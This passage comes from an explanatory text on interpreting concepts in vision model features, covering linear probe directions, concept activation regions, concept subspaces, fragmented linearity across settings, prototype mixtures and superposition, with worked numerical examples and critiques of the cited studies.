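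The annotators in the experiment by Wong and colleagues had a related task, but they saw five features at once. Their answers therefore tested the explanation as a whole and didn't show which features they understood.

### Passing some tests and failing others

A direction can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a direction that records grass in a dimension with zero weight in the class heads, as described earlier, could meet the detection, specificity and recognition conditions but fail the use condition.

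Conversely, a direction can have a large effect on the model's output without matching a concept people have a word for. In the running three-class example, the direction with the largest effect on the odds between zebra and horse is $(3,-1,0)$, scaled to length 1. A unit step along it changes the log-odds by 3.16, compared with 3 for a step along stripes. It means "more stripes and a less horse-like body", which has no everyday word. The features that Norrenbrock and colleagues' model shared between birds and cars are a real example.

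A direction can also be specific to a concept yet miss many examples of it. The detectors that Doumanoglou and colleagues learned for the ResNet-18 had high precision but low recall. If a zebra picture scores low on a stripe detector like these, the zebra may well have stripes.

### A worked check of "stripes" for zebra

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose we have a ResNet-50 cut at the penultimate layer, a reading direction from a probe, and a collection of striped and unstriped pictures that includes animals, fabrics and road markings.

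We test the probe on 400 new pictures, 100 for each combination of stripes and grass:

| Pictures | Correct | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| stripes and grass | 96 | 2.0 |
| stripes, no grass | 78 | 1.4 |
| grass, no stripes | 72 | 0.6 |
| neither | 94 | 0.0 |

The overall accuracy is 85%, so the direction meets the detection criterion. But adding grass raises the average reading by 0.6 whether or not there are stripes, while adding stripes raises it by 1.4. The direction is 43% as sensitive to grass as to stripes, so it fails the specificity criterion. We refit the probe on a training set with equal numbers of all four combinations of stripes and grass. On the same kind of test, stripes now raise the reading by 1.4 and grass by 0.1, and accuracy in the worst group is 86%, so we keep this direction.

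To test whether the classifier uses stripes to tell zebras from horses, we take 50 photographs of zebras and edit out only the stripes. Our writing direction is the average of the original features minus the edited features, without rescaling. Its inner product with $w_{\text{zebra}}-w_{\text{horse}}$ is 2.7, so removing this amount of stripes should divide the odds of zebra against horse by $e^{2.7}\approx15$. Feature differences between random sets of pictures, scaled to the same length, give inner products with a standard deviation of 0.8, so 2.7 is well outside their usual range.

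That average holds by construction for the 50 photographs we used, so we test 100 other zebra photographs. Subtracting the writing direction from their features changes the classifier's answer for 38 of them. Editing the stripes out of the photographs changes it for 44, including 35 of the same 38, so subtracting the direction reproduces most of the effect of removing real stripes. The other 53 photographs stay "zebra" under both changes, so the classifier has enough other evidence for those.

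To test recognition, we have 20 people who haven't been told the word "stripes" study the examples and judge 30 new pairs each. They choose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 56% for directions from random sets of pictures. However, 11 of them describe the direction as "stripes" and 6 as "zebras". Both answers are reasonable because zebras fill most of the strongest examples. When we repeat the test with new participants and no pictures of zebras, 16 of the 20 write "stripes" or "lines", and they choose correctly 79% of the time.

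After these checks, we can call the direction "stripes" for this layer and for photographs like the ones we tested. We would need a separate test to find out whether it also works for drawings.

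## Where a single direction is not enough

A stripes direction that passes every test on photographs may fail on drawings, because adding stripes to a drawing can move the features in a different direction. An encoder can also represent a concept in several separate regions of feature space, or spread it over many dimensions, so that no single vector describes it. With a linear head, we can compute the exact effect of adding any vector on the class scores, so we can't tell from those scores whether the vector describes the concept well.

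### Concepts in separate regions

Training with linear heads pushes the encoder to make the classes linearly separable, but the loss doesn't require the same of concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. We can put numbers on their example by using the same vector for each class's features and its weights:

| Class | Stripes | Features and weight vector |
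|---|---|---|
| tiger | yes | $(1,1)$ |
| zebra | yes | $(-1,-1)$ |
| lion | no | $(1,-1)$ |
| cow | no | $(-1,1)$ |

Every animal scores 2 for its own class and at most 0 for any other, so the classifier is always right. But no hyperplane separates the striped animals from the others. It would need $a\cdot z+b$ to be positive for tiger and zebra and negative for lion and cow, but the two values in each pair add up to $2b$, which can't be both positive and negative. The difference of means is zero, because both groups have the average $(0,0)$. Turning a lion into a tiger moves the features by $(0,2)$ and turning a cow into a zebra moves them by $(0,-2)$, so the average change from adding stripes is also zero.

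Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure how close a feature vector $h$ lies to the $n$ examples with the concept, $h_i^+$, and subtract its closeness to the $n$ examples without it, $h_i^-$:

$$\rho(h)=\frac1n\sum_i\kappa(h,h_i^{+})-\frac1n\sum_i\kappa(h,h_i^{-})$$

The kernel $\kappa$ is a function that decreases with distance, such as $e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}$. With this kernel, $\rho$ is 0.37 for the tiger and the zebra and −0.37 for the lion and the cow. In practice, *Concept Activation Regions* fits a support vector machine with a kernel of this type, which needs fewer stored examples. The part of feature space that this machine assigns to the concept is called the concept activation region (CAR).

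Crabbé and van der Schaar compared these regions with linear probes on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. On new examples, the regions were clearly more accurate than the probes, especially in the later layers. They attribute the smaller gap in the early layers to the larger number of dimensions, which makes linear separation easier.

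The TCAR score is the share of a class's pictures that fall inside a concept's region. Its correlation with the true share of pictures that show the concept was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for the three networks, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. This is good evidence that the regions detect concepts, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses those concepts. The TCAR score doesn't depend on the class heads, so replacing the zebra head with random weights would leave it unchanged.

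Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the feature space doesn't change the regions if the kernel depends only on distance. Stretching the features, which training doesn't rule out either, can change a region because it changes distances. Stretching never affects whether a separating hyperplane exists.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts need more than one number. "Colour" is an example, since a category with $N$ alternatives can vary in up to $N-1$ independent ways. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) therefore define a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of one or more directions. They find these subspaces in the last feature map before pooling:

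1. Sparse subspace clustering writes each feature vector as a weighted sum of as few others as possible, then groups vectors that help to reconstruct one another.
2. PCA finds the main directions of each group, and an estimate of the group's dimension determines how many to keep.
3. All directions orthogonal to every concept form one more subspace, the orthogonal complement.

A feature vector then splits into one part per subspace, $h=\sum_l h^{(l)}$. As with single directions, each part contributes an exact amount to the logit, here $w_c\cdot h^{(l)}$.

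In the running example, the zebra weights are $(2,1,0)$ and the picture has the features $(1.5,1,4)$. Suppose "coat" is the plane spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and "horse shape" is the line along $(0.6,0.8,0)$. The features then split into a coat part, $(0.75,0,4)$, and a horse-shape part, $(0.75,1,0)$, which contribute 1.5 and 2.5 to the zebra score. These contributions would be the same for any other pair of axes spanning the coat plane, so a subspace is less arbitrary than a set of separate directions inside it.

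Within a subspace, however, the effect of a unit step depends on the step's direction. A unit step in the coat plane can change the zebra score by anything from −2 to 2. The coat part has length 4.07, but most of that comes from the third feature, which has zero weight in the zebra head. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore report two maps for each concept, one for how strongly it is present and one for how much it contributes.

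The split of a vector into one part per subspace is unique only if no subspace overlaps with the span of the others. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two subspaces share a direction, which is a weaker condition. Three different lines in a plane satisfy it, but a vector in the plane can be written as a sum of parts along them in infinitely many ways. The weaker condition probably caused no problems in their experiments, because the concepts used only a fraction of the available dimensions.

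To measure how much of a class head the concepts cover, they calculate $\eta=1-\lVert w_c^{\perp}\rVert^2/\lVert w_c\rVert^2$, where $w_c^{\perp}$ is the part of the weight vector in the orthogonal complement. For ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, they counted the concepts needed for $\eta=0.5$:

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions (approximate) |
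|---|---|---|---|
| sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| k-means, then PCA in each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| PCA alone | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that single directions require 30 times as many concepts as subspaces. But the single directions cover half of the weight vector with fewer dimensions in total, so the subspaces give a shorter explanation only if people can understand 44 dimensions as one concept. For a police van, the five subspaces seemed to show windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. Forcing the subspaces to be orthogonal made the result worse. On a photograph of a golden retriever, the orthogonal methods no longer distinguished the head from the fur.

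The number of subspaces also depends on training. Averaged over the ten classes, three concepts from the original ResNet-50 covered more of the weight vector than 30 from the retrained version, although the two networks have the same design.

### Settings without a common direction

A concept may have a clear direction in one kind of picture and a different one in another. Sonthalia and colleagues, whose results for "two" and "three" came up at the start, distinguish three meanings of "linear". One is linear separability, as defined there. The other two concern pictures $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the concept:

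- **Directional linearity:** $h(x')-h(x)=\alpha v$, with the same $v$ for every pair but possibly a different $\alpha$.
- **Additive linearity:** $h(x')-h(x)=v$, so the length of the step is the same too.

Suppose the features of handwritten digits move from $(0,0)$ for "two" to $(1,0)$ for "three", while those of raised fingers move from $(0,3)$ to $(0,4)$. The two steps are at right angles, yet the line $4z_1+z_2=3.5$ separates all the twos from the threes. Nor does an identical step guarantee that the classes can be separated this way. With a single feature, if the twos are at 0 and 5 and the corresponding threes are at 1 and 6, the step is always 1, but no threshold separates the two numbers.

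The study tests directional linearity. Its 46 encoders include networks trained on class labels, on captions and on pictures alone. The researchers divided the pictures for each of ten concepts into settings, such as dots, fingers, digits and rendered spheres for number, or faces and hands for age. Within each setting, they chose the pairs of similar pictures so that the total distance between paired feature vectors was as small as possible. They then used the cosine to compare the differences:

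1. Within a setting, compare each difference with the average of the others.
2. Across settings, compare the average difference from one setting with the differences in another.
3. Repeat both comparisons with differences between randomly chosen pictures, and test whether the real cosines are higher.

The table shows how often they were significantly higher. The last column is Kendall's rank correlation across the 46 models between the average cosine within settings and the average cosine across them:

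| Change | Within a setting | Across settings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% | 0.52 |
| ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% | 0.77 |
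| dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| all tests | 99.1% | 52.2% | |

Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for agreement within settings but disagreement across them. They suggest that dogs, horses and age transfer well because their visual cues stay the same across settings. A dog has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, while three dots and a handwritten 3 share no such cue.

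The percentages aren't directly comparable between rows. Dogs and horses had about 151 pictures per class in each setting, number had 100, and attributes such as "wet" had only 30, so some of the low figures may be due to a lack of data. Attributes with more settings also had to pass a stricter test.

The pairing step also inflates the agreement within a setting. The average difference equals the difference of means however we pair the pictures. But pairing similar pictures removes much of the remaining variation, so each difference points more nearly along that average, even if the average is only sampling noise. If pairing halves the squared length of the differences, we would expect an average cosine of about 0.13 from 30 pairs with no concept present. The random comparison doesn't include this effect, because it uses unpaired pictures. Most of the displayed cosines are far above 0.13,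 so the bias can't explain them, but it may have helped some weaker cases to pass. Shuffling the concept labels within a setting and pairing again would give a fairer comparison.

We can also use the cosines to estimate the angle between two settings' directions. For SigLIP, a model trained on captions, the direction from dots has an average cosine of 0.54 with the differences for spheres, and the spheres' own direction has an average of 0.77. If the part of each difference outside the spheres' direction is unrelated to the dots' direction, the cosine between the two directions is roughly $0.54/0.77=0.70$, an angle of 45°. For dots and fingers in a vision transformer trained on class labels, the same calculation gives $0.04/0.59=0.07$, or 86°.

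The researchers also report a fragmentation score, the share of cross-setting comparisons that don't beat chance. That vision transformer scored 0.67 for number and 0.92 for cleanliness, while CLIP scored 0 and 0.08. But CLIP's cross-setting cosines for number were only 0.08 to 0.29, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the settings share one direction.

Finally, they used the direction from one setting to classify pictures in another. Models with more agreement across settings did better, with rank correlations of 0.77 for number, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for sunniness. They set the threshold using five labelled pictures per class from the new setting, so the test shows that the direction can transfer, but not that the complete probe can.

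### Sums of mixtures of prototypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different picture of how features encode concepts. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels, and suggest that its features are sums of mixtures. Each mixture combines a few prototypes, or archetypes, of one kind. One patch of a picture might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If $a_{ij}$ is prototype $j$ of group $i$, the feature vector is

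$$h=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad z_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j z_{ij}=1$$

where $S$ contains the few groups that are active. The amounts in a group add up to one, so a patch can become browner only by becoming less of some other colour.

With a linear head, each group in such a vector contributes the weighted average of its prototypes' scores. Suppose the colour prototypes are brown at $(1,0)$, white at $(0,1)$ and black at $(0,0)$, and a class has the weights $(2,1)$. Then brown contributes 2, white 1 and black 0. Changing a black animal to brown raises the score by 2, but changing a white one to brown raises it by 1. The effect of brown is therefore defined only relative to the colour it replaces, and the colour group cannot contribute more than 2.

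It also changes how we should measure how much of a concept is present. If orange lies at $(1.5,0.5)$, its inner product with the brown direction is 1.5, higher than brown's own value of 1. A reading direction would therefore rank an orange patch as browner than a brown one. Measuring the distance to the brown prototype avoids this mistake.

The main theoretical argument is based on the attention step in a transformer block. Each attention head (unrelated to the class heads) outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, and the step adds the outputs of several heads. But the vectors come from the picture itself, so the argument doesn't establish a fixed set of prototypes shared by all pictures. It also doesn't cover the non-linear layers in transformer blocks.

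Fel and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as preliminary. With ten prototypes per image, their method reconstructed image patches about as well as their sparse autoencoder did. But the prototypes had an advantage, because the method fitted new ones to each image while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. The prototypes also tended to be active in clusters, as we would expect if there were separate groups, but other structures could produce the same pattern.

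Even if the proposal is right, features from one layer don't determine the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments. The same features could therefore come from two groups of three prototypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such groupings.

### More concepts than dimensions

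Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. According to *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), this is possible when the concept directions are nearly orthogonal and only a few concepts are active at once. For example, the autoencoder that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 has 32,000 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, with about eight active per patch.

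To see why both conditions matter, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be unit vectors at an angle $\theta$, and let $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2$. Reading the first concept along its own direction gives

$$v_1\cdot h=a_1+a_2\cos\theta$$

The term $a_2\cos\theta$ is interference. With a cosine of 0.1 and amounts of 1 and 5, the reading is 1.5 instead of 1. As in the stripes-and-light example, we can remove the error with a reading direction that ignores the second concept:

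$$r_1=\frac{v_1-\cos\theta\,v_2}{1-\cos^2\theta}$$

For stripes at $(1,0)$ and horse shape at $(0.6,0.8)$, the direction that measures stripes independently of horse shape is $(1,-0.75)$. A picture with the features $(1.5,1)$ has a stripes reading of 0.75 along this direction, which equals its stripes coefficient in dictionary B.

This correction stops working when there are more directions than dimensions. If we add a third concept at $(0,1)$, only the zero vector is orthogonal to both horse shape and the new concept, so a linear reading of stripes can no longer exclude both. By the Welch bound, any 32,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.036 in absolute value.

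Two random directions in that space have a typical cosine of the same size, about 0.036. If eight concepts are active in equal amounts and their overlaps have random signs, the typical error in reading one of them is $0.036\times\sqrt7\approx0.10$ of that amount. With 200 active concepts, the error would be about 0.51, which is why superposition requires sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active at once.

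Fel and colleagues found more overlap than this. The directions in their dictionary started out random and became more tightly clustered during training. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder places more directions where the features vary most, so some of the clustering may come from the method. The dictionary also contained pairs of almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Each pair may be the two ends of one axis, which the dictionary has to store as two directions because it doesn't allow negative amounts.

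Interference may also cause errors in practice. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that answer questions about pictures. In tasks that involved two colours, the models made more mistakes or were less confident when the colours' vectors overlapped more. This correlation doesn't show that the overlap caused the errors, because similar colours tend to have similar vectors and are harder to tell apart in any case.

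They showed more directly that the vectors matter by replacing one colour with another inside the model, which made it describe a red rose as blue. For a colour with vector $v_A$, they subtracted $(h\cdot v_A)v_A$ and added $(h\cdot v_A)v_B$. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.6, the reading along $v_A$ afterwards is still 60% of what it was, even if the replacement succeeds.

### Steps outside the data

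Real images occupy only part of feature space, but a linear head returns a score for every point in it.

Suppose a picture has the non-negative features $(0.5,2)$, and a class has the weights $(-1,1)$. Moving the features along $(-0.6,0.8)$ raises the score by 1.4 per unit. After about 0.83 units, the first feature reaches zero, and moving further makes it negative. After ten units, the features are $(-5.5,10)$ and the score has risen from 1.5 to 15.5. In a ResNet-50, no picture can produce these features, because the outputs of the final ReLU are never negative. The new score therefore doesn't describe how the classifier would respond to any picture.

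Shorter steps can also leave the data. Fel and colleagues moved in a straight line from one real DINOv2 patch vector to another and found that the points in between soon moved away from the data, while paths from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to it. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because a path through real patch vectors stays near them by construction, whereas a straight line starts at distance zero from a finite sample and has to move away from it. It would be better to compare the line's distance from the sample with the usual distance from a new patch to the sample.

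The result also fits their proposal less well than they suggest. A sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. Straight lines can leave the data if different patches use different groups of prototypes, but then the cause is the switching between groups rather than the mixtures.

Fel and colleagues recommend moving towards a prototype $a$ instead of along an unlimited direction. With a linear head, the score then changes by a limited amount:

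$$s_c\big((1-t)h+ta\big)=(1-t)\,s_c(h)+t\,s_c(a),\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

At $t=1$, the score equals the prototype's score. Moving the whole feature vector also replaces everything else in the picture, so to change only the colour we would need to know which part of $h$ belongs to the colour group.

A simpler safeguard is to measure real pictures along the reading direction and stay within the range of their values. This limits the step size, but the resulting combination of features may still be one that no real picture has.

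### What better models and larger dictionaries can fix

Separate regions can be less of a problem when there are enough dimensions. A linear boundary fails in the four-animal example because the features lie in a plane. If they formed the corners of a tetrahedron, a plane could separate any group of them from the rest. ResNet-50 has enough dimensions for this, and neural collapse would let a linear probe find any concept that is constant within each class. But there is no such guarantee for concepts that vary within classes. Using a later layer doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Crabbé and van der Schaar found that linear probes had the largest disadvantage there.

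A larger dictionary can assign one direction to tiger stripes and another to zebra stripes. Each has an exact effect on every class score, but a person still has to recognise that they belong to the same concept. A larger dictionary also works for a concept that fills a plane. If only one direction may be active at a time, twelve directions spaced 30° apart leave a residual of at most 26% of a vector's length, and 24 evenly spaced directions leave at most 13%. The number needed grows very quickly with the dimension, so this approach is impractical for a subspace of 44 dimensions. Adding directions to the same space doesn't remove interference between them.

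Fragmentation appears to shrink in models with stronger linear structure. For every concept that Sonthalia and colleagues tested, models with more agreement within settings also tended to have more agreement across them. They don't claim that one causes the other, and differences in training data could produce both. A larger dictionary wouldn't give the settings a shared direction, because it could store one direction for "three" in digits and another for "three" in fingers.

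Linear methods can also fit the mixture account if we allow several directions per concept. de Senneville and colleagues accept that image features are sums of mixtures, but read each type of attribute with one linear map, which has a separate direction for each possible answer. The map approximates how a language model's answer to a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, responds to small changes in the image features. With 16 training examples and a choice of four colours, the map was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a trained linear probe and 90.0% for the full language model. For object names, the linear probe did best, at 86.8% compared with 82.3% for the full model. A linear reading can therefore lose a lot of information about one attribute and none about another, even in the same encoder.
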